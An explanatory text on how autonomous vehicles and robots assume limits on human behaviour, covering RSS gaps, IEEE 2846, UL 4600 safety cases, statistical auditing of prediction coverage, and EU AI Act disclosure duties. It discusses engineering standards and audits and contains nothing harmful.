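Longer gaps mean fewer cars on the road. The table shows how many 5 m cars could use one lane per hour at 20 m/s if they all kept the minimum gap.

| Assumed braking ahead | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | about 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | about 1,020 |

The bottom row treats the car in front as if it could stop on the spot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption makes normal traffic impossible. A longer gap also leaves more room for other drivers to cut in, so even caution affects how people drive, and not always safely. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, acknowledges that the braking RSS requires can also be uncomfortable for passengers and use more fuel.

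No driver, human or robotic, can know how hard the car in front is able to brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values for what drivers may assume about each other. These values could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) uses its limits on other drivers both to predict how they will move and to divide the blame if they exceed those limits. It compares the limits with the assumption that no comet lands on the road. The car isn't held responsible for a collision caused by a comet, or by another driver who cuts in recklessly. But a limit that divides blame fairly can still predict behavior poorly. Reckless drivers are much more common than comets, and passengers get hurt whoever is at fault. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the police found the speeding driver most at fault,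 but the company still had to change its software. An auditor should ask how often people exceed the limit, even when everyone agrees that they shouldn't.

### A standard that names the limits but not the values

In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users for developers of automated driving systems to consider. Developers have to consider these assumptions, but the standard doesn't prescribe RSS or any other method. A later white paper by IEEE (2023) shows how several formal safety models can use the assumptions.

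Slides that IEEE (2022) prepared shortly before publication explain how the standard works. It starts from seven common situations:

- driving behind another road user
- driving next to one
- driving between two others
- meeting a pedestrian or cyclist who is crossing the road
- meeting oncoming traffic
- crossing an intersection where everyone is visible
- crossing an intersection where something hides other road users

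For each situation, the working group identified the movements that could bring the other person closer to the car and set a limit on each. When the car is behind someone, the only limit is on how hard that person brakes. When someone is crossing the road, the sample in the slides lists limits on the person's speed, rate of turning and response time.

The limits are symbols, such as $\beta_{\max}$ for the hardest braking, and the developer has to supply the numbers. The standard requires the limits to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Because it doesn't specify a rate, one developer might plan for behaviour that occurs once in a thousand encounters and another for behaviour that occurs once in a million, and both could reasonably say they had followed the definition.

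In January 2022 the working group knew of only two precedents in regulation. One, a United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, classes braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but this applies to the automated car's own braking. The other, a German rule, lets a car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². This is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, so the driver in front can't brake much harder, however much a self-driving car alarms them. By contrast, anyone in a hurry can exceed the 1.6 m/s assumed in factories.

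A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025, advises developers on how to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and validate them (IEEE, 2025). Developers validate the values by analysing what their safety model produces and comparing it with their performance objectives. This is useful because a value has to work in the car, but the analysis alone doesn't show that people keep within the limit. A developer could also come to favour a value because it makes the ride smoother.

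The 2022 standard lists its own checks, including formal methods, simulation, closed-course testing and driving on public roads. According to the slides, these check whether a safety model uses the assumptions, and the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for them. In the example given, a monitor confirms that each planned path takes the assumptions into account, which it could do perfectly even if an assumption were false.

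The working group lists an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, as complete but awaiting publication. Its stated scope is almost identical to the original's, so there is no sign yet that it will add numbers.

IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the working group's page, notes that IEEE 2846 "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios" and makes a similar statement about IEEE 3321. IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in prediction or perception. The factory formula includes an allowance for errors in locating the person, but developers of automated vehicles have to deal with these errors separately. IEEE 2846 would therefore not have addressed the main fault in Uber's software, which kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle.

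One of the slides makes the stronger claim that other standards only ensure that a vehicle follows best practice, and that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk. But a framework that sets no values leaves the developer to choose the level of risk and defend it, for instance in a safety case under the standard UL 4600.

Still, limits could have helped in some of the robotaxi crashes. Zoox's software predicted with too much confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going. A safety check that allowed for any braking up to $\beta_{\max}$ would have had to cover the possibility of the car stopping, regardless of the predictor's confidence. The standard also describes intersections where other people ignore the right of way, which is relevant to Cruise's left turn.

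### Assumed values and recorded traffic

The standard leaves the values open, so Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to find them in real traffic, and knew of no earlier attempt. They used drone recordings from the campus of RWTH Aachen University in Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings cover almost three hours on weekdays and include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

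Their program treated each car in turn as the self-driving one, looked for four situations from the standard and recorded how the people around it moved. They used the largest value in each category as its limit. The table gives their results for braking by a road user directly ahead. The last column applies the rank argument from the 2022 planner, which gives a one in $n+1$ chance that the next case exceeds all $n$ recorded ones.

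| Road user ahead | Recorded cases | Hardest braking | Chance that the next case is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | 0.95 m/s² | 1 in 4 |
| Cyclist | 132 | 2.46 m/s² | 1 in 133 |
| Motorcyclist | 17 | 1.94 m/s² | 1 in 18 |
| Car or other vehicle | 328 | 2.01 m/s² | 1 in 329 |

Certad and colleagues warn that the pedestrian figure may not be representative. The figure for cars isn't a safe limit either. At a rate of one in 329, a self-driving car that follows 50 others a day would encounter one that exceeds it about once a week. That rate is only approximate, because the same vehicle can appear in several cases.

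Nobody made an emergency stop in front of another car during those three hours, or the figure would be much higher. With 2.01 m/s², the RSS formula gives a gap of zero at 20 m/s, but the formula doesn't apply here because its proof requires the assumed braking ahead to be harder than the rear car's own 4 m/s². A direct calculation gives a gap of about 1.5 m. If the car in front then braked at 8 m/s², the self-driving car would hit it in just over half a second.

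Certad and colleagues intend their results to help designers define the limits within which a car operates safely, and also to help set up tests. The results seem suited to testing, because a tester who wants to simulate ordinary traffic needs to know that drivers on a campus road rarely brake harder than 2 m/s². But a designer defining safety limits needs to know what drivers do in the rare cases when something goes wrong.

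Other published braking values vary widely. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) lists 3.0 m/s² from ordinary driving on a city ring road, a suggested maximum of 6.0 m/s² and an emergency value of 6.5 m/s², along with the 2.01 m/s² from Aachen. If the RSS example assumed that the vehicle ahead brakes at 6.0 m/s², the gap would be 32 m, compared with 45.4 m under the German rule. Developers could find support in the literature for either gap.

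The same study shows how a value can change meaning when somebody reuses it. Its researchers needed to know how hard a human driver brakes when a remotely driven vehicle in front makes an emergency stop. The Aachen figure is a maximum for cars in front, but the cautious value for a driver behind is a minimum, because the danger is that the driver brakes too gently. The researchers say finding realistic values for human braking is beyond the scope of their work.

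IEEE 2846 includes a minimum braking deceleration for the driver behind, and Certad and colleagues extracted a value of 0.0001 m/s² from 352 cases involving vehicles. A driver who braked that gently from 20 m/s would need 2,000 km to stop. The program had presumably found a moment when somebody barely slowed, which doesn't show how hard that person would have braked in an emergency. To measure that, researchers need recordings of drivers who had to brake.

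Some of the maximum values have the opposite problem. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road in front of a car was recorded at 8.24 m/s, or almost 30 km/h. Few people can sprint that fast, so this may be a tracking error or somebody on a scooter. When the limit is the largest value recorded, a single bad track can set it. Designers who accepted this limit would have to assume that anyone at the kerb might move that fast.

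Dividing traffic into situations can also hide the behaviour that matters. Certad and colleagues found 4,416 cases of a car passing a pedestrian whose path would not cross its own, and these pedestrians moved sideways at no more than 0.22 m/s. But a pedestrian who steps off the pavement in front of the car is counted under a different situation, crossing the road, which had 1,464 cases. The 0.22 m/s limit therefore describes only people who stayed on the pavement, and doesn't show how often people step off it. A car that relies on this limit needs to detect very quickly when it no longer applies.

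There is more evidence for walking speed. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* compiles measurements from earlier research, and the slides show some of them. People walked at up to 1.8 m/s in a laboratory and jogged at up to 4.0 m/s. Pedestrians crossing illegally at an intersection averaged 1.8 m/s and reached 4.6 m/s. The highest value listed is 12.4 m/s, which is possible but a poor basis for designing a car, since it is roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter in history.

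Compared with these numbers, the factory's 1.6 m/s is plainly a convention about walking. Some people walk faster, and anyone who runs moves much faster. It may still be a good convention for a work cell with trained staff, generous allowances and an arm that stops quickly. In a hospital, where a nurse may run to an emergency, the maker would need to measure how fast people move.

None of these recordings includes a self-driving car or a robot, so a designer who takes a limit from them has to assume that the machine won't make people move more extremely than they did without it. This is a weak form of the no-influence assumption. It is much more plausible than assuming that people ignore the machine altogether, but unusual driving can put people in situations that rarely arise in ordinary traffic, as it did with the motorcyclists who ran into Zoox's test cars.

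The remedy is to count how often drivers brake harder than the limit once the cars are in service. As in the Boeing calculation, supporting a claim that fewer than one driver in 10,000 does so would require about 30,000 encounters in which none did. At the rate of the Aachen recordings, that would take roughly 270 hours of filming at one site. A robotaxi fleet could record that many encounters in a short time with its own sensors, and every encounter would involve one of its cars.

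## Safety cases, and how an auditor can test an assumption

Some standards, such as IEEE 2846, name the assumptions but leave the numbers open. The developer then has to defend the numbers, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An auditor can check that a safety case is complete by reading it, but testing whether its assumptions are true also involves cameras and statistics.

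### How a safety case is put together

A safety case is structured as a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top. Engineers divide that claim into smaller ones until each of the smallest rests directly on evidence, such as a test report. They also record why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these trees, has a separate symbol for assumptions, which engineers attach to the claims that depend on them.

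One branch of a safety case for the invented hospital robot might contain the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The robot is acceptably safe for carrying medicines along the hospital's corridors. |
| Smaller claim | In at least 95% of encounters, the person stays inside the prediction region. |
| Evidence | Prediction errors measured on film of people walking in corridors. |
| Assumption | The robot's route and speed do not change the probability distribution of people's paths. |
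| Defeater | Visitors stop when the robot approaches. |

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. The designers can answer it with new evidence, change the robot, or record it as a remaining doubt. If a safety case lists no defeaters, most likely nobody looked for any.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, look for defeaters by writing "challenge claims", which state how a claim could fail, and then searching for evidence that it has failed. For the hospital robot, the challenge claim would be that people near the robot walk differently from the people on film. This is useful because engineers who look only for evidence that supports their claims will usually find some.

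The same researchers list three sources of gaps in a safety case: weak evidence, an incomplete division into smaller claims, and assumptions that fail once the system is in use. A careful reader can find the first two by reading the safety case, but not the third, because the tree of claims doesn't change when visitors start stopping for the robot. Some assumptions are never written down. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a body that publishes guidelines for vehicle software, points out that people writing a safety argument make assumptions implicitly as well as explicitly.

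An assumption can also change as it passes from one team to another, so Kim and colleagues recommend tracing where assumptions enter a system and how they change across it. The hospital robot's prediction team might assume that people keep walking. The braking team, relying on those predictions, might then assume that the robot will rarely need to stop hard, and choose weaker brakes. This second assumption depends on how visitors behave, even though it seems to be about machinery.

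### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is the US standard for evaluating the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and similar products. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is 291 pages long. Its publisher is a non-profit, separate from UL Solutions, the testing company that certified the shop robot Tally.

When the first edition of UL 4600 came out, UL explained that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), "safe" in UL 4600 means that the remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so whoever writes the safety case has to decide what "safe" means.

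The standard does provide long lists of prompts, which are topics the developer has to consider, ranked from mandatory to recommended, along with known pitfalls. The scope statement (UL, 2023) includes risks to which pedestrians contribute, biased or incomplete data, imprecise simulation models, and changes in behaviour over the product's life. An auditor could use any of these to question the no-influence assumption. But the scope statement does not single out changes in behaviour that the vehicle itself causes, and it describes the prompt lists as non-exhaustive.

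The rule on exclusions may be the most useful part for an auditor. A developer may exclude a difficult condition from the vehicle's intended use, but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle not meant to drive in snow, whose safety case must still cover snow because it may fall without warning during a trip. The developer has to argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and give evidence that such stops will be rare enough. By the same logic, a maker who excludes visitors who react to the robot would have to show what the robot does when a visitor reacts, and how often that happens.

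UL 4600 mostly excludes how people react as drivers or supervisors. If a vehicle is designed to give a driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether it gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was of the same kind. An auditor of a machine that relies on a person to step in therefore needs another standard as well.

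UL 4600 also concentrates on road vehicles. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), says that many of its prompts apply to other autonomous machines, but that it makes no specific attempt to provide extensive prompts for them. A hospital robot's maker could use the method, but would have to identify hazards involving lifts, beds and small children on its own.

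### Who does the assessing

Companies conformed to the first edition of UL 4600 through a self-audit and an independent assessment, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, last updated in 2021, explains that the company's own experts did the substantive technical assessment. The independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, meaning that a reader could follow each claim to its evidence.

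The hospital robot's safety case could pass that audit. Its claim about prediction regions cites a real report on real film as evidence, and the assumption has its own entry. An assessor who checks only for completeness has no reason to ask whether the film showed a robot.

Mobility Engineering reported that the independent assessor could also be an employee of the company. UL has revised the standard twice since then, so a hospital should check what the current edition requires. The hospital should also ask who paid the assessor and what the assessor examined.

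Anyone can read the questions a safety case has to answer, because UL (2019) released a draft of the standard for personal use that is nearly identical to the first edition. Companies don't have to publish their answers. The same guide says that they need not show the safety case to the public or to any third party, and that the assessment report gives the degree of conformity without the safety case's contents.

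### Measurements that can show a claim to be false

UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the safety case against experience, using safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, which must relate to a particular claim. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, that figure is only a measurement until somebody works out how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate and which claim is false if there are more.

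They describe indicators partly as a way to notice an assumption that "isn't as true as you thought it was in the real world". In slides for a public talk, the developer Edge Case Research (2020), which worked on the standard, listed "Are assumptions in the safety case true?" among the questions indicators should answer.

If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false, but as Ratiu and colleagues stress, the claim can also be false when the threshold hasn't been crossed. Suppose the hospital claims that its robot gives way to people and uses collisions as the indicator. If visitors always jump aside, the collision count stays at zero even though the robot never gives way.

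Misses, when people leave their prediction regions, are a leading indicator because they can give warning before anyone is hurt, whereas collisions are a lagging indicator of harm that has already happened. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later results from lagging ones. If misses rise for six months and near-collisions don't, the misses may be a poor warning sign, or the robot may be braking well.

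Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One monitor detects a loss that no lower-level indicator warned of, which means an indicator was missing. Another detects when a new violation arrives before staff have finished analysing the last one. The proposals are sensible, but the researchers present them as initial work and have not yet validated them.

### TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo

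Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025 that the testing company TÜV SÜD had done a third-party audit of its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, which lets a car ask a person for information about an unusual situation. The work took several months.

For the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's written policies on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process, then interviewed employees to check that they follow them. It assessed the programme against a best-practice document on assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and the international standard ISO 15026-2. According to Waymo, the programme followed all the AVSC guidance and met the requirements of the ISO standard.

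The auditors spent several days on site watching Waymo's remote assistance operation and reviewed how the company trains its staff. They found the programme followed another AVSC best practice. This part of the audit covers some of what UL 4600 leaves out, since the effectiveness of human helpers is outside that standard's scope.

Waymo's announcement doesn't mention assumptions, shortcomings, or any claim that the auditors questioned. According to the announcement, TÜV SÜD checked that Waymo has good procedures for making a safety argument and uses them. That is worth knowing, since a company without such procedures would probably miss more of its own mistakes. But it isn't evidence that anyone outside the company tested, or even listed, any assumptions about how other road users behave.

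Waymo's cars used the recalled software that let them pass stopped school buses until early November 2025, so TÜV SÜD's audit probably overlapped with its use. This doesn't show that TÜV SÜD did its job badly, because an auditor who interviews staff about how they write claims would have no particular reason to discover what a car does when a bus driver switches on the flashing lights.

### Finding every use of the assumption

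An auditor testing the no-influence assumption starts with the maker's written entry for it, if there is one. The auditor then assumes that people do react to the robot, checks each claim in the safety case, and marks every claim that loses its support.

In the hospital robot's case, the claim about prediction regions fails first. The claim that the robot can brake from full speed within half a metre still holds, because it depends only on the robot and the floor. The evidence also relies on the assumption in less obvious ways. The maker may have estimated the collision rate by driving a simulated robot among recorded walkers. It may also have shown that a software fault was fixed by rerunning an old incident with the new software and the visitor's old path. Both pieces of evidence assume that people would have walked the same way whatever the robot did, even if neither report uses the word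 "assume".

The auditor also has to state the assumption in a form that a measurement could contradict. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as their example of a testable assumption, because statistical tests can compare observations in service with the calibration data. Taken literally, "the robot has no effect on anyone" is false as soon as one visitor steps aside for the robot, and the hospital learns little from that result. Adding a tolerance makes the result useful. For example, the assumption could be that the robot's presence raises the share of people who leave their prediction regions by no more than two percentage points.

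### Could the test subjects react?

Before relying on any evidence from simulation, the auditor needs to do a quick check that the simulated people react to the robot. The auditor runs the same scene twice with the same random numbers, once with the robot passing straight through the crowd and once with it parked in a corner. If the simulated people follow identical paths both times, they can't react to the robot, and no number of test runs could have shown that real people do.

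If the paths differ, the simulated people do react to the robot, but perhaps not as visitors would. For example, they might all swerve smoothly round it, whereas some visitors might stop to take a photograph. The auditor should ask what reactions the simulator allows and compare how often each occurs in the simulator and in film from the hospital. The same check applies to tests with volunteers, who can react but may have been told how to.

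### Comparing people with and without the robot

The most direct test is to film the same stretch of corridor with and without the robot. The auditor runs the prediction software on both sets of film and counts how many people leave their prediction regions in each.

If the robot runs in the morning and the comparison film comes from the evening, any difference may be due to the evening visitors. To avoid this, the auditor could choose 20 similar hours and randomly pick ten in which to run the robot. If the robot has no effect, the labels "robot" and "no robot" are arbitrary, so the auditor can calculate the difference in miss rates for each of the 184,756 equally likely ways of dividing the 20 hours into two sets of ten. If the real division gives a larger difference than 99% of the others, chance is a poor explanation. This method shuffles whole hours, so a busy hour or a party of ten visitors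 doesn't distort it.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether the robot causes more misses. If an auditor tests 100 people in each condition and records 5 misses when the robot is absent and 12 when it is driving, the auditor can't be confident that the robot caused the increase, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in that direction about 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 435 people in each condition.

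Finding no difference doesn't prove there is none. If both groups of 435 had a miss rate of exactly 5%, the margin of error on the difference would still be about three percentage points, wider than the two-point tolerance, so the assumption would not have passed.

Some proofs, like the 2022 crowd planner's, fail only if people's reactions depend on the robot's path. For these, the auditor also has to compare two ways of driving. If the maker filmed with a robot present and later made it drive faster, the auditor needs to compare the old driving with the new, because comparing a corridor with and without a robot tests something the proof doesn't need.

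### Twenty-four misses in 200 encounters

Once the robot is in service, the auditor can test the promise itself. Suppose the maker promises 95% coverage per encounter, and a separate camera films 200 independent encounters. An encounter counts as a miss if the person leaves the prediction region at any moment. If the promise is exactly true, the auditor should expect about 10 misses, but the camera records 24.

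With a miss rate of 5%, the number of misses $X$ follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(X \ge 24) = \sum_{k=24}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{200-k} \approx 0.00007.$$

The observed coverage is 88%, and a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 8% to 17%. If the robot's true coverage were as high as promised, about one audit in 14,000 would produce a result this bad. Unless the count is wrong, coverage in this corridor is lower than promised.

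The auditor has to check that the count of misses and the maker's promise use the same unit. If the maker promised 95% at each of five prediction steps, the risk of a miss can reach 25% over an encounter, so 24 misses in 200 encounters would be well within the promise. A hospital that reads "95% safe" in a brochure can't tell whether the figure applies to each step or to the whole encounter.

The number of calibration recordings matters too. A promise like the 2022 planner's is an average over possible batches of recordings, so an unlucky batch gives lower coverage even if nothing has shifted. With 2,000 recordings the effect is small. With 100, the chance of 24 or more misses rises to about 1.7%, or one audit in 60. The maker could then plausibly blame the misses on a small, unlucky batch, but the hospital's visitors would be no better protected.

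The 24 misses also don't prove that the no-influence assumption is the one that failed. The hospital may have opened a children's clinic since the maker filmed, or a sensor may have slipped on its bracket. To find the cause, the auditor also needs the comparison with and without the robot.

### No misses, and people who walk together

If the camera records no misses at all in 200 independent encounters, the largest miss rate $p$ still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

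$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 1.5\%.$$

The result therefore comfortably supports the promise of 95% coverage, but not a claim of 99%. It applies only to the mix of people and places in the sample. If 20 of the 200 encounters were with people on crutches, the same calculation for that group gives 14%, so the hospital knows little about how well the robot predicts them.

An auditor should be slightly suspicious of a perfect score. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of no misses in 200 encounters is about one in 29,000. The margins may be far wider than needed, which is safe but makes the robot slow, or the camera may have lost sight of people when they did something unexpected, which would make the score worthless.

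Zero misses can't establish the no-influence assumption either, because visitors may react to the robot constantly and still stay inside wide regions. This matters if the maker wants to shrink the regions because of this result, since people may then react more strongly, as in the entrance hall example.

All these figures depend on the encounters being independent, and in a hospital many of them aren't. Families walk together, and if a child stops to look at the robot, so does everyone holding the child's hand. Take an extreme case in which the 200 encounters come from 50 groups of four, and everyone in a group does the same thing. The 24 misses are then six groups, when the auditor expected two or three. The chance of six or more is

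$$\sum_{k=6}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{50-k} \approx 0.038.$$

The chance of seeing the same count has risen from one in 14,000 to about one in 26, which is suggestive but much easier to dismiss. The good result is also weaker, because no misses among 50 groups only rules out miss rates above 5.8%, which isn't enough to support the 95% promise.

Real groups fall somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two members of a group of $m$ people, the encounters carry about as much information as

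$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 encounters are worth 125. The simplest remedy is to pick one person at random from each group and count only that person. Regulars need similar treatment, because 200 encounters with the same five porters reveal a great deal about five porters.

### After an update and during service

The count restarts after any update that changes how the robot drives. UL 4600 requires developers to address the risks of software updates and prompts them to consider whether the indicators need updating too. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it also requires them to link the data for each indicator to the configuration that produced it. Without that link, a maker could reach 200 encounters by combining 50 from each of four software versions. Fifty encounters are too few to support the promise for any one version,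 even with a perfect score.

Some updates don't affect driving, so the auditor can compare the robot's speeds, routes and passing distances before and after the change. If they are the same, there is little reason to expect people to behave differently, and the old encounters may still count. A robot that meets 40 people a shift needs five shifts to reach 200 encounters, so repeating the count is practical, although the groups and regulars will make it take longer.

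During service, the auditor or the hospital repeats the test on each new batch, which can cause false alarms. Even if the promise is true, a batch of 200 will contain 16 or more misses about 4% of the time. If that many misses triggered an alarm, a hospital that tested a batch every week would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

With the alarm set at 21 misses, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% a year. If the true miss rate doubled to 10%, each week's batch would have about a 44% chance of setting off the alarm, and the chance of detecting the change within four weeks would be roughly 90%. A hospital that finds four weeks too long has to accept more false alarms or record more encounters.

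The maker and the hospital should agree on the threshold and the consequences before anybody sees the data, because afterwards it is tempting to explain misses away. If the maker persuades the auditor that eight of the 24 people behaved untypically and shouldn't count, 16 misses in 192 encounters remain, and the probability of a result at least that bad rises from one in 14,000 to one in 31. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as a film clip in which the camera was knocked sideways, but excluding visitors for behaving strangely would remove most of what the test is meant to detect.

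The agreement should also cover what happens when the alarm sounds. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that range from larger margins and lower speeds to keeping the vehicles out of certain areas and, in the extreme case, grounding the fleet. For the hospital, 21 misses could suspend the 95% figure and keep the robot out of the entrance hall. A second alarm under those restrictions could take the robot out of service, since the restrictions evidently didn't work. The figure would return only after new recordings and another full batch of encounters. A week in which the camera was broken should count as a week without evidence, because otherwise someone could avoid recording misses by leaving it broken.

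### Checklists and argument-based audits

Engineers disagree about how much of such an audit a standard should prescribe. A prescriptive checklist lists the hazards, tests and pass marks in advance. In an argument-based audit, such as one under UL 4600, the auditor starts from the developer's explanation of why the system is safe and looks for its weak points.

One argument for checklists is that they cost less. Neither a hospital buying its first robot nor the small company selling it can pay for months of specialist work. Two assessors using the same list and stopwatch should also reach the same result, so the hospital can compare bidders and a regulator can spot the worst products. The factory formula for protective distance has this advantage, because an integrator can't persuade an assessor to change a calculated distance of 1.1 m.

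A safety case leaves more to its author's judgment. UL 4600 lets the author define acceptable risk. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, describes it as a process framework that has no required test criteria and that companies may use as guidance instead of for certification. Two robots could both conform while their makers tolerate very different miss rates, and a buyer who saw only the two assessment reports wouldn't know about the difference.

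But whoever writes a checklist has to foresee the hazards. A list for hospital corridors will probably include trolleys and wet floors, but it may omit the passage outside the physiotherapy gym, where patients who are learning to walk again stop every few steps. An auditor has a good chance of finding that passage by asking why the maker expects people to keep moving, and no chance by asking whether the floor is dry. A fixed number can also stay in use after its justification no longer holds, as the pilots' reaction time did, and makers tend to design for whatever is on the list.

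But to find the passage, an auditor has to know enough statistics to ask what the film showed, and enough about hospitals to go and look. For a fleet of driverless trucks, UL Standards & Engagement expects a safety case to answer thousands of questions about sensors, braking, timing assumptions and so on. No auditor can test every answer, so the result depends on which ones the auditor picks.

In practice, companies combine the two approaches. Mobility Engineering quotes Beuse, an executive at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying that anybody who picks up UL 4600 "has work to do" and must also take account of more prescriptive guidelines from industry and standards bodies. UL 4600 is itself something of a mixture, since its prompts list topics to cover without prescribing the answers. In its audit of Waymo, TÜV SÜD compared the company's way of making arguments with published best practice.

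An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could plant a false assumption in a realistic safety case, give the case to ten auditors working from a checklist and ten working from the argument, and record how many in each group find the assumption and how long they take. If most of the auditors working from the argument missed it, the extra cost of their method would be hard to defend.

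Independence is harder to measure than skill. A maker who chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year. This affects both kinds of audit, but it probably does more damage to the argument-based kind, where an auditor can be lenient by not asking follow-up questions. The buyer or its insurer could pay instead, or a regulator could assign auditors by lot. Auditors could also publish how many assumptions they tested and how many failed, which would reveal no trade secrets. A hospital would then have reason to be wary of an auditor who had tested 300 assumptions and never found a false one.

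## What European and United Nations rules require makers to disclose

An auditor who wants to test an assumption needs the maker's documents, which the maker can withhold unless a law or contract requires disclosure. Two European laws matter most for robots. The AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to write down their assumptions. The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the safety of machines in general and applies from 20 January 2027. Its list of required documents does not mention assumptions. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery out of most of the AI Act, so the hospital robot now falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation.

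### What the AI Act requires in writing

Annex IV of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires a maker's technical documentation to describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The no-influence assumption belongs in that description because it was a design choice with a rationale. Lindemann and colleagues could have built an interactive planner in 2022 and gave reasons for not doing so. Annex IV also requires datasheets on the training data and an account of the system's limitations and foreseeable sources of risk.

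Article 10 requires makers to formulate their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent, and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system, including the setting's "behavioural" features. The maker of the hospital robot makes such an assumption when it uses film of an ordinary corridor to represent people walking near a robot. The article covers training, validation and testing data. Calibration data arguably count as validation data, though the maker might object. The Act's definition of validation data includes data for tuning a system's "non-learnable parameters", and the radius of a prediction region is arguably one of those.

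Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or endanger health or safety. It doesn't explicitly require makers to disclose their assumptions, so a maker who has never questioned the no-influence assumption might leave it out. That omission would be hard to defend, because people have given way to robots in published experiments, which makes the reaction foreseeable.

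| Provision | Authority | Outside assessor | Deployer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, technical documentation | Yes | Yes, if the law requires one | No | No |
| Article 10, data | Through the documentation | Through the documentation | Only what reaches the instructions | No |
| Article 13, instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish |

The fullest account of the assumptions therefore goes to people who will probably never see the corridor, while the hospital gets only the instructions.

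Small and medium-sized companies may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the European Commission has to design. The Omnibus extends this option to somewhat larger companies. If the form has only one line for design choices, a start-up could comply without explaining what its safety margins depend on.

The Omnibus also adds a duty for the original maker of a high-risk system. If another company rebrands or substantially changes the system, the maker must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes. This would have helped in the earlier example of the doctoral student whose software ended up in a hospital robot. A supplier of a component must also agree in writing what information it will provide, but this requirement exempts most free and open-source software, and researchers often release their work under such licenses. A company that downloads an open-source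 crowd planner would therefore have to find the no-influence assumption in the paper.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

These three provisions apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), a robot's software is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

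In the Omnibus, the European Union excluded software used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency from the first condition. Prediction software still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its maker describes it as a tool for planning efficient routes. The law firm Paul, Weiss similarly advises that realistic failure modes can make a system high-risk, whatever its stated purpose. An outside assessment doesn't meet the second condition if the robot needs it only because its radio might cause interference.

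The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For safety components and products under Article 6(1), they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

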